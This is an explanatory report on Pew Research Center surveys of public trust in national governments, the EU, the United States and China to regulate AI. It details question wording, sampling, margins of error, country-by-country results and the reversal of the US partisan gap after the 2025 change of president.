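# Pew surveys on public trust in governments, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI

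## What did Pew ask, whom did it ask, and when?

In spring 2025 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization that takes no policy positions, asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various authorities to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported these figures in October 2025. In August 2024 and February 2026, Pew also asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The American surveys use different wording and a different answer scale from the 25-country survey, so this report treats their results separately.

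### The wording

The 25-country figures come from the Global Attitudes Survey, Pew's yearly cross-national poll. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the full wording of its item on AI regulation, called the trust question here. A topline lists a poll's questions with the overall percentages for each answer. The trust question begins "How much trust do you have in each of the following countries and organizations" and continues "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The two favorable answers were "a lot of trust" and "some trust", the two unfavorable ones were "not too much trust" and "no trust at all", and respondents could also say they were not sure. The trust share is the percentage who chose either of the first two answers, and the distrust share is the percentage who chose either of the next two. People who were unsure or refused to answer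 stay in the total, so the two shares rarely add up to 100.

Pew asked each respondent to rate the United States, China, the European Union and the respondent's own country. Kenyans, for example, rated Kenya, and the question didn't mention the Kenyan government or any regulator. Poushter and colleagues discuss the answers as trust in governments, which is a natural reading, though a person asked about "the United States" may also have been thinking of its companies, courts or president. For Americans, the United States is also their own country, so a single result (44%) is reported for both.

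The American confidence question does name the government. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025), it asked "How much confidence do you have in the U.S. government" and then gave nearly the same task, "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". The five levels were a great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much and none, and "Not sure" was again an option. A parallel item used the same scale to ask about confidence in "U.S. companies" to "develop and use" AI "responsibly". Pew randomized which of the two came first. It also showed the scale from the top down to some people and from the bottom up to others, so that any effect of the order of the options would even out. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) repeated both items with the same wording.

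Lack of confidence means the percentage who answered "not too much" or "none". Pew counts "some trust" as trust in the trust question, but in the confidence question "some" is the middle of five levels, and Pew's headline figure excludes it. That difference alone can change the American results considerably.

Pew did not define "regulate" or "effectively" in either question. Someone who wants strict rules and someone who wants hardly any can therefore both report "some trust" in the same government while having different ideas of what effective regulation is. Pew also did not ask in either question how much regulation people want, but measured that separately in August 2024.

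Outside the United States, an earlier question in the survey described AI as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. Many people needed this description. In Kenya, 49% had heard or read nothing at all about AI, yet 82% rated their trust in their own country to regulate it. These groups must overlap, so at least roughly three in ten Kenyan adults rated their country on regulating a technology they had heard or read nothing about before the survey. Pew gave Americans the same description in August 2024 but had dropped it by February 2026.

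### The interviews

Pew collected the answers in four rounds.

| Interviews | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Question | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | ±1.6 | Confidence, with company twin | April 2025 |
| January 8–April 26, 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries | ±2.5 (Australia) to ±4.7 (Kenya) | Trust | October 2025 |
| March 24–30, 2025 | 3,605 US adults | ±1.9 | Trust | October 2025 |
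| February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | ±1.6 | Confidence, with company twin | June 2026 |

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported in April 2025 that 62% of Americans lacked confidence in the government on AI, but Pew had done the interviews in August 2024, before that year's elections. The figure therefore describes opinion under President Joe Biden. It is seven months older than the March 2025 round, although the report came out just after that round.

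Fieldwork for the 24-country round also took more than three months. According to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), interviewers in Indonesia started on January 8, twelve days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and those in Italy finished on April 26, three months after it. Respondents therefore answered the item about the United States in different political circumstances, and the published national totals can't be corrected for this.

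Pew interviewed nobody in China, so the result for China reflects only outside opinion, whereas the EU result includes respondents from nine member states and the US result includes Americans. Excluding the American sample would lower the US median only slightly, from 37% to about 36%.

Pew asked its US panel the trust question in March 2025, but asked about awareness of AI, and excitement or concern about it, in a separate survey of 5,023 people in June. In the other countries, the same people answered all the questions. Pew can therefore use these data to test whether excitement about AI goes with greater trust among Greeks, for example, but not among Americans.

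### How Pew found its respondents

Pew selected all its samples at random rather than letting people volunteer. In 13 countries (Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten in Europe), interviewers telephoned randomly drawn numbers, usually a mix of landlines and mobiles, and tried each up to five times. In ten others, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and Turkey, they went door to door. Pew's contractors first drew a random set of districts or villages, then households within them, and then one adult in each household. The Indian survey covered 350 villages and urban wards and ran in twelve languages. Australians answered through an existing panel, 99% of them online.

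The Nigerian sample excludes the states of Adamawa, Borno and Yobe because of the security situation there, and the Turkish sample excludes areas damaged by the 2023 earthquake. Some respondents spoke to an interviewer at the door, while others filled in a web form alone. People may answer more politely in person, and this could explain some of the difference between the results from countries such as Nigeria and Australia.

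In the United States, Pew surveys its American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Since 2018, Pew has recruited members by mailing letters to randomly selected home addresses and inviting the adult in each household who has the next birthday. In March 2025, 3,460 members took part online and 145 spoke to an interviewer by phone.

Few of the people Pew first approaches complete any given survey. For the March 2025 round, Poushter and colleagues report that 11% responded to the recruitment survey, 73% of those Pew then invited to join the panel agreed, 35% of those who joined were still active, and 89% of the panelists sampled for that round completed it. The product is about 2.5%, which Pew rounds to a cumulative response rate of 3%. Gottfried and colleagues also report 3% for February 2026, as does the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How the U.S.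 Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* for August 2024.

A response rate this low biases the results only if the people who drop out think differently about the subject from those who stay. Pew tries to correct for such differences by weighting answers so that the sample matches the known makeup of the population. If young men form a smaller share of the sample than of the country, for example, each young man's answer counts for more. In the 24 countries other than the United States, the weights cover gender, age and, except in Nigeria, education. The American weights also include race, religion, party, internet use and volunteering. Volunteering is sensible to include because people who join a survey panel are probably more public-spirited than average. But there is no official count of how many Americans trust institutions, so if distrustful people are also less likely to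 answer surveys, weighting will correct for that only in part.

### How exact the percentages are

A margin of error tells how far a result may be off merely because Pew interviewed a sample instead of everybody. Pew uses the customary 95% level: if it could repeat the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a result near 50%, where the margin is widest, the formula is

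margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) × √d

Here n is the number of interviews and d is the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses through weighting and through interviewing people in clusters, such as several households in one village. In South Korea, n was 1,042 and d was 1.65. The first two terms give 3.0 points, and multiplying by 1.28 for the design effect gives the 3.9 points that Pew Research Center lists for the country. India's sample was nearly twice the size of Australia's (3,545 against 1,829), but its margin is wider (2.9 points against 2.5) because its design effect was 3.20 and Australia's was only 1.21.

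Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. Throughout this report, "Republicans" and "Democrats" include independents who lean toward each party, as they do in Pew's results. In March 2025 the margin for each party was 2.7 points; in February 2026 it was 2.3 for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats. Changes over time are less certain than single results because both surveys contribute error. If two surveys each have a margin of 1.6 points, a shift between them has to exceed about 2.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

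The published margin of error doesn't account for other kinds of mistakes, such as a misleading translation or a higher refusal rate among some groups than others.

### The median

Pew summarizes the results with a 25-country median, which is the middle value when the national percentages are put in order. For trust in the EU, the percentages range from 72% in Nigeria to 26% in Brazil. South Korea ranks thirteenth at 53%, so the median is 53%.

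The same procedure gives Pew's separate figures for members and nonmembers of the EU. The nine members in the survey, from the most to the least trusting, are Germany (71%), the Netherlands (68%), Spain (61%), Hungary (56%), Sweden (54%), France (47%), Poland (44%), Italy (42%) and Greece (38%). Sweden is fifth of nine, so the median is 54%. The other sixteen countries have no single middle one, so their median is halfway between South Korea, eighth with 53%, and India, ninth with 44%. That gives 48.5%, but Pew reports 48%, presumably because it calculates from unrounded percentages.

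The median counts each country equally, so India, with more than a billion people, has the same weight as Sweden, with about ten million. It therefore does not measure the share of all people in these countries who trust the EU. It also differs from the average of the same 25 figures, which would be about 50%.

Pew calculates the median for each answer separately, so the medians need not add up to 100%. For the EU they add up to 102%: 53% trust (the figure for South Korea), 34% distrust (Hungary) and 15% not sure (Italy). Each headline figure therefore depends on the country in the middle and has that country's margin of error. The two-point gap between trust in people's own country (55%) and trust in the EU (53%) is too small to show that the public prefers one to the other. Trust in the United States and China is lower by much more than any of these uncertainties.

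## Which governments do people trust to regulate AI, country by country?

In 20 of the 25 countries, people trusted their own country to regulate AI about as much as, or more than, they trusted any outside power. The exceptions were Nigeria, Greece, Kenya, Spain and Argentina. The table lists the trust shares that Poushter and colleagues published for spring 2025, ordered by trust in respondents' own country. The last column gives the percentage who had heard or read nothing at all about AI.

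| Country | Own country | EU | US | China | Heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 35 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 | 43 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 | 18 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Australia | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 | 8 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 | 25 |
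| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 | 8 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 | 8 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 | 13 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 | 27 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 32 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 | 5 |
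| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 | 11 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 | 9 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 28 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 17 |
| **Median** | **55** | **53** | **37** | **27** | **14** |

### How each regulator fares

Indians trust their own government to regulate AI far more than people in any other country surveyed do. 89% trust it, including 71% who have "a lot of trust". Israel has the next-highest share giving that answer, at 39%, and the share is no more than 30% in the other 23 countries. Most of the trust in the table is therefore milder. In Germany, for example, 70% trust their government, but only 22% trust it "a lot".

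In Greece, 73% distrust their own country on AI regulation, including 33% who have no trust at all. Distrust also exceeds trust in Italy, Brazil and Argentina. Americans split almost evenly, partly along party lines, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% distrusting it. Most Americans chose one of the middle answers, either "some trust" (37%) or "not too much" (32%).

Trust in the EU to regulate AI varies widely among its members, with a 33-point gap between Germany and Greece. It varies even more outside the EU, with a 46-point gap between Nigeria and Brazil. In each of the three Latin American countries surveyed, 35% or fewer trust the EU. In Britain, which left the EU in 2020, 56% trust the EU, nearly the same as the 57% who trust Britain to regulate AI.

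Trust in the United States to regulate AI is highest in Nigeria (79%), Israel (70%), India (64%) and Kenya (62%), and lowest in France (21%), Turkey (23%), Mexico (24%) and Sweden (25%). In both neighboring countries, more people distrust the United States than trust it, by 56% to 33% in Canada and 60% to 24% in Mexico. The share of people with no trust at all is 42% in Turkey, 39% in France and 32% in Canada.

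Majorities trust China to regulate AI in only four countries: Nigeria (79%), Indonesia (64%), Kenya (61%) and South Africa (57%). Trust is lowest in Japan, at 7%, followed by the United States and Poland, at 13% each. The share of Japanese who chose "a lot of trust" rounds to zero, and about half of Australians and Americans have no trust at all in China. Europeans differ more on China than on most questions in the survey. Hungarians are almost evenly divided, with 43% trusting China and 46% distrusting it, while Poles distrust it by 75% to 13%.

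### Which regulator people prefer within a country

The medians put the four regulators in a neat order, but few countries have exactly that order. To compare regulators within a country, one first has to know how large a gap must be before it means anything. The same people rated all four, so the usual margin of error for a single percentage doesn't apply directly. The margin for the gap between two regulators depends on how many people trust one of them and not the other:

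margin of the gap = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n) × √d

Here b is the share of respondents who trust, say, the United States but not the EU, c is the share who trust the EU but not the United States, and n and d are the number of interviews and the design effect, as before. The gap is b − c. Pew's topline doesn't list b and c, so one can only try plausible values. South Koreans trust the United States five points more than the EU. The margin of error for that gap is 3.9 points if a quarter of them trust just one of the two, and 5.5 points if half do. It therefore seems sensible to treat gaps of five points or less as ties, and gaps of six or seven as probably real but not certain.

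Applying that rule to all 25 countries gives the following counts.

| Pair | Clear leads | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Own country and EU | Own country in 10, EU in 3 | 12 |
| EU and US | EU in 12, US in 5 | 8 |
| US and China | US in 13, China in 4 | 8 |

The EU's median is 16 points above that of the United States, but the EU has a clear lead in fewer than half of the countries. Its largest leads are in Germany (38 points), the Netherlands (33), and Sweden and Australia (29 each). More people trust the United States than the EU in India (by 20 points), Israel, Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria. A sample with more European countries would have raised the EU's median, and one with more African countries would probably have raised the medians of the United States and China.

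Nigeria is the most striking exception to the global pattern. Nigerians trust the United States, China and the EU to regulate AI more than they trust their own country, by 33, 33 and 26 points. 47% have a lot of trust in the United States and 44% in China, compared with 17% in Nigeria. Greeks also trust all three outside powers more than their own country, with the EU 16 points ahead of Greece, but they are skeptical of all four and trust the outside powers much less than Nigerians do. Kenyans trust the United States and China more than their own country, by 8 and 7 points.

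In six of the nine EU member states surveyed, people trust the EU and their own country about equally, and in France, Hungary and the Netherlands the two percentages are identical. This may be because people don't distinguish much between the two, which would be reasonable, since the EU makes the main AI law and national authorities carry out much of it. Spaniards lean toward the EU by six points, while Poles clearly prefer Poland, by nine.

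In Mexico (by 14 points), Indonesia (10), Turkey (9) and South Africa (7), more people trust China than the United States to regulate AI. Argentines also lean toward China, but their four-point gap counts as a tie. In Mexico and Turkey, more people distrust China than trust it, but even fewer trust the United States. In Indonesia and South Africa, majorities trust China, and people there also have a more positive general view of China than of the United States, according to Poushter and colleagues.

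### People who are not sure

A low trust share can mean that people distrust a regulator or that they have no opinion about it. Similar shares of people in Japan (43%) and France (47%) trust the EU to regulate AI. But in Japan only 21% distrust the EU and 37% are not sure, while in France 46% distrust it and 7% are not sure. Among people with an opinion, about 67% in Japan (43 ÷ 64) and 51% in France (47 ÷ 93) trust the EU.

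Doing the same for every country changes the ranking considerably. Nigeria stays at the top and Brazil at the bottom, but Japan rises from a tie for seventeenth to ninth, and Australia, where only 6% are unsure about the EU, drops from fifth to about thirteenth. The median rises from 53% to about 63%.

Both ways of counting have drawbacks. Dropping the unsure means assuming that they would divide like everyone else if they had to choose, and there is no evidence for that. If every unsure Japanese respondent chose, trust in the EU could be anywhere from 43% to 79%. The ordinary trust share groups "I don't know" with "I don't trust them." The 43% is the better measure of active support for the EU in Japan, while the 21% who distrust it is more useful for judging whether the Japanese are hostile to the EU as a regulator.

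People in Japan are also more willing to judge some regulators than others. While 37% are unsure about the EU, 27% are unsure about the United States, 21% about their own country and 20% about China. Similarly, 34% of Argentines and 24% of South Koreans are unsure about the EU. From a distance, the EU is less familiar to people than a country is.

### How informed are the answers?

In India, 35% of adults told Pew they had heard or read nothing at all about AI, and another 19% didn't answer that question. Yet 93% rated their trust in India to regulate AI, and 89% said they trusted it. At least 24% of Indian adults must therefore have trusted their country to regulate AI despite having heard nothing about AI before the interview (89 + 35 − 100). The real share is probably larger, because this minimum assumes that everyone who didn't express trust had heard nothing about AI.

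Respondents in less-informed countries were probably applying their general opinion of a country rather than judging its AI policy, and Pew's findings in better-informed countries suggest that many others did the same. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, compares respondents by their overall view of each power. Among Poles, 61% of those with a favorable view of the EU trust it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Among Turks, the figures are 57% and 12% for the United States, and 55% and 21% for China. In all 25 countries, people with a favorable view of China are more likely to trust it on AI. This doesn't prove that general opinion determines the answer, since someone might like the EU partly because of how it regulates technology. But few people can have formed their view of China or the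 United States mainly from AI rules.

Still, Indians answered differently depending on whether they were asked about India, China or the EU, even if their answers are weak evidence of what they think about AI. Only 27% trust China, and 31% gave no rating for the EU because they were unsure or refused to answer, compared with about 6% for India.

Politeness toward an interviewer at the door could also have raised some ratings. Interviews were door-to-door in ten countries: Israel and the survey's nine middle-income countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey). Those nine also had the largest shares of people who had heard nothing about AI, a quarter or more in each. Their medians, calculated here from the national percentages, differ unevenly from those of the sixteen high-income countries.

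| Median trust share | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine middle-income countries | 54 | 42 | 50 | 39 |
| Sixteen high-income countries | 55 | 54 | 36 | 22 |

Politeness does not seem to have pushed up every rating in the middle-income countries. Compared with high-income countries, trust there is higher for the United States and China, about the same for people's own country, and lower for the EU. Nigerians also rated their own country far below the others. Israel offers a little more evidence, because interviewers went door to door there too, yet trust in the EU (54%) and China (22%) is exactly at the high-income median. Israelis' trust in the United States (70%) is well above the median, but the two countries' close alliance is an obvious explanation.

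Interview mode probably isn't the main reason for the differences, but it could explain some of them. Mode, income, awareness of AI and region overlap too closely for their effects to be separated with these data. To isolate the effect of mode, Pew would have to randomly assign people within one country to different interview modes.

### What has changed since the interviews

AI rules in the EU and China have changed since spring 2025. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect on February 2, 2025, during Pew's fieldwork, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In China, the Cyberspace Administration began requiring labels on AI-generated content on September 1, 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity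 Law with a new article on AI took effect on January 1, 2026.

Pew has since asked the question in other places. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026), a 37-country survey published on September 17, 2026, has a chapter on trust in China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News International (*Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). The newspaper reports that a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trust China, 35% trust the United States and 34% trust the EU. It also reports that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trust China more than the United States or the EU.

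The trust results don't cover all 37 countries. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says they cover "12 countries and regions". That would fit the newspaper's account if Pew asked the question in twelve places and seven of them were middle-income, but this is only a guess. Either way, headlines about China leading the world in trust on AI are based on a small part of the survey.

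Comparing the new medians with those for the nine middle-income countries in 2025 mostly means comparing different publics, because in 2025 Pew surveyed none of the places the newspaper names. The 2025 medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. That order seems to have reversed within a year, but people in Bangladesh and Pakistan might have preferred China in 2025 as well if Pew had asked them.

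A real shift toward China is nevertheless plausible. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, reported in July that views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened, putting China ahead in most of the countries surveyed. According to The News International, Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher who worked on both AI reports, connected the two findings, saying that favorable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year. Trust on AI closely followed general opinion in 2025, so one would expect trust in China on AI to have risen too. Confirming this would require new answers from countries Pew had already surveyed on the question, such as Indonesia or Mexico.

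## Who within each country trusts which regulator, and why did the US party gap reverse?

Between August 2024 and February 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the US government to regulate AI. During that time, the presidency passed from Joe Biden, a Democrat, to Donald Trump, a Republican. In most other countries too, supporters of the governing party have more trust in their own country to regulate AI than other people do. People may therefore be judging whoever is in power rather than AI policy.

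### The reversal in the United States

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI in August 2024. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked confidence. Pew worded the question identically both times, so the figures are comparable. Lack of confidence fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. If the party margins of error in 2024 were about the same as in 2026, each change has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either.

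The national figure rose much less, from 62% to 67%, because the two changes partly canceled out. Counting independents who lean toward a party, Americans divide about evenly between the two, so each party gets a weight of one half:

August 2024: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 54 = 62

February 2026: 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 74 = 67.5

The Republican change lowered the national figure by 4.5 points and the Democratic change raised it by 10, for a net rise of 5.5 points. Rounding and people who lean toward neither party account for the small difference from Pew's 67%.

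Pew's March 2025 survey falls between these two, but it used the trust question, so its percentages don't belong on the same trend line. It does show that Republicans were already the more trusting party two months after Trump's inauguration. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 38% distrusted it, while 36% of Democrats trusted it and 56% distrusted it (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

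Fox News polls of registered voters show a similar reversal. In April 2023, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had "a great deal" or "some" confidence that the government could properly regulate AI. In June 2025, the figures were 30% for Democrats and 52% for Republicans. These shifts were almost equal in size, and the national figure barely changed, from 39% to 38%. The exact changes are less certain than the reversal because the polls are smaller than Pew's, with about 1,000 voters each, and Fox added web interviews after 2023.

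### How Americans rate the EU and China

Americans as a whole trust the United States (44%) and the EU (43%) about equally to regulate AI, but the parties differ widely. Among Democrats, 54% trust the EU, 18 points more than trust the United States. A third of Republicans trust the EU, about 21 points fewer than trust the United States.

The parties also differ on whether the United States should work with other governments on AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Democrats who trust the EU on AI may like its stricter rules, or they may simply view international institutions more favorably, and Pew's question can't distinguish between these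 explanations.

China has few supporters in either party. 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrust it to regulate AI.

### Who trusts which regulator in other countries

In most countries surveyed, people who support the governing party are more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI, according to Poushter and colleagues. They don't publish the percentages for each country, so the size of this gap is known only for the United States.

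Pew counted people as government supporters if they identified with a party in power at the time of the interviews. In a coalition, any member party counted. German supporters of the Social Democrats and the Greens, for example, formed one group, and Brazil's group covered eleven parties. Where different parties controlled the executive and the legislature, Pew used the party that held the executive. It counted everyone else as a nonsupporter, including people who identified with no party.

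This method probably understates how far government and opposition supporters disagree, because many nonsupporters are neutral toward the government. But in a handful of countries, nonsupporters were less likely to answer the question, which could exaggerate the gap because it would lower their trust share even if they were no more distrustful.

Pew also compared people by their opinions, age and education. The table gives one example for each comparison, with the more trusting group first.

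| Groups compared | Country and regulator | Trust shares | Gap (points) | Where Pew found a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable and unfavorable view of the US | Turkey on the US | 57 and 12 | 45 | All 24 countries outside the US |
| Favorable and unfavorable view of the EU | Poland on the EU | 61 and 17 | 44 | Nearly all countries |
| Ideological right and left | Australia on the US | 53 and 15 | 38 | 15 countries |
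| More excited and more concerned about AI | Greece on Greece | 51 and 16 | 35 | 19 countries |
| Unfavorable and favorable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD) | Germany on the EU | 78 and 43 | 35 | Nine European countries, each with its own right-wing populist party |
| Ages 18–34 and 50 or older | Spain on China | 54 and 21 | 33 | 19 countries |
| More and less education | UK on the EU | 67 and 49 | 18 | 19 countries |

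Several of these examples are the largest gaps of their kind, so they aren't typical. Among countries where Pew found a gap in the direction shown, the median gap is 17 points for both ideology and views of right-wing populist parties, 23 for excitement about AI and 13 for age.

#### Ideology and populist parties

People on the right generally trust the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left do, and in some countries they trust the EU less. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trust the EU, compared with 61% on the right. The American parties fit this pattern, as Republicans favor the United States and Democrats favor the EU. Turkey is an exception, since 30% of people on the left trust the United States, compared with 16% on the right. Pew did not ask about ideology in India, Indonesia or Kenya.

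People on the right may trust the United States more because Trump is president, or they may have trusted it more under Biden too. Finding out would require a comparable survey from the Biden years.

Pew classified a party as populist if at least two of three outside sources did: two surveys of political scientists and a list maintained by academics and journalists. Pew then compared people with favorable and unfavorable views of each party, so "supporters" here are people who like a party, whether or not they vote for it. In Germany, people who like the AfD trust the EU less and the United States more than other Germans do.

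People who support their national government don't always have more trust in regulators in general. In Hungary, where Fidesz was in power during the survey, 45% of people with a favorable view of the party trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 65% of those with an unfavorable view.

#### Age, education and excitement about AI

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to trust China to regulate AI in 19 countries, and to trust the United States in ten. In Nigeria, 82% of adults under 35 trust the United States, compared with 65% of those 50 and older. Part of the age gap on China arises because older people in several countries were more likely to say they weren't sure. Younger people also tend to view China more favorably in general.

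People who are more excited than concerned about AI tend to trust all the regulators more. In Greece, 62% of the excited group trust the EU, compared with 30% of the concerned group. In Brazil, 58% and 30% trust the United States, and in Mexico, 56% and 32% trust China. People who expect good things from AI may worry less that anyone will regulate it badly. This is a more likely explanation than approval of a particular policy, because the regulators have very different AI policies. Trusting people may also be more optimistic about both governments and technology.

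#### Overlapping groups

Pew compared these groups two at a time without holding their other characteristics constant, but the groups overlap. In Spain, 45% of people aged 50 and older are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 24% of those under 35. Older Spaniards also trust China much less, so age alone would create some gap in trust in China between concerned and excited Spaniards.

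A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 60% of excited Spaniards were young and 40% old, while 30% of concerned Spaniards were young and 70% old. Suppose also that excitement had no effect on trust in China among people of the same age. Using the actual trust shares for the two age groups, the results would be:

excited: 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 21 = 41%

concerned: 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 21 = 31%

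Excited people would appear 10 points more trusting even though excitement made no difference. Separating such effects would require comparing excited and concerned people of the same age, education and politics.

### Are people judging AI policy or the party in power?

The change of party in the White House probably explains most of the reversal in the US party gap. Overall trust in the federal government moved in the same way. Pew regularly asks Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the results by party, and they resemble those on AI.

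| Question | Period | Republicans | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: lack confidence in government on AI | Aug. 2024 to Feb. 2026 | 70 → 61 | 54 → 74 | 62 → 67 |
| Fox News: confident government can regulate AI | Apr. 2023 to June 2025 | 31 → 52 | 50 → 30 | 39 → 38 |
| Pew: trust Washington always or most of the time | May 2024 to Sept. 2025 | 11 → 26 | 35 → 9 | 22 → 17 |

Most of the shift in general trust in government happened within three weeks of Trump's inauguration. By February 9, 2025, Democrats' trust in Washington had dropped to 15% and Republicans' had risen to 20%. Few people could have learned much about the new administration's AI policy by then. According to Bell, members of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than members of the other party since the 1970s.

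Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports even larger changes. In September 2025, 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted the executive branch. Republican trust had risen 83 points in a year, but trust among the whole public was about the same.

But AI policy changed along with the presidency, so Democrats had a policy reason to lose confidence as well. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The Washington Times (2026) describes his administration as focused on deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness. In August 2024, 64% of Democrats worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Dislike of Trump and concern about weak AI regulation would both have lowered Democrats' confidence.

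Republicans provide a better test because, in August 2024, 55% of them also worried more about too little regulation than too much. If these Republicans had judged the government by its AI policy, deregulation should have made them less confident, but overall Republican confidence rose. This favors the partisan explanation but doesn't prove it, because the overall rise was only 9 points and could have come entirely from Republicans who didn't want more regulation.

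Changes in how people feel about AI don't explain the reversal well, because most of the rise in Democrats' concern came before the change of president. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president, and then only to 51% in June 2025.

Americans seem to judge AI policy more independently of party when asked about it directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports a survey from February and March 2026, about the time of Pew's latest interviews. Although Republicans held the White House, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats. Opinions of AI mattered at least as much as party. Among people who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive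 effects. That last group had only 84 people, so its figure could be off by more than 10 points.

Republicans are also less enthusiastic about Trump's AI policy than about Trump. In *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that they judge the two separately, because 42% were unsure about his handling of AI policy and only 18% disapproved. Many Republicans had apparently not formed an opinion.

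Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats say their own party is better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party say neither is, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Party loyalty explains why the gap reversed better than it explains why confidence is low. Even with a Republican president, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. Dissatisfaction with AI policy may be part of the reason, as may a wider distrust of the federal government. In September 2025, only 26% of Republicans trusted it always or most of the time.

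Pew could investigate this further by checking whether panelists whose trust in the government to regulate AI changed between the two surveys also changed their trust in the government in general. It could also randomly assign some people to a question about a specific AI rule that doesn't name the president, and others to a question that describes the same rule as Trump's or Biden's policy.

### Polls and policy since February 2026

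Later polls suggest that Republicans remain less critical than Democrats of the government on AI, although none repeats Pew's question. In CBS News' May 2026 poll, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, two-thirds of adults thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided.

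In an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026). The figure for Congress was 54%.

The parties disagree less about whether AI needs more regulation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the same month that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. Many Republicans evidently want stricter rules but are less critical than Democrats of an administration that has resisted them.

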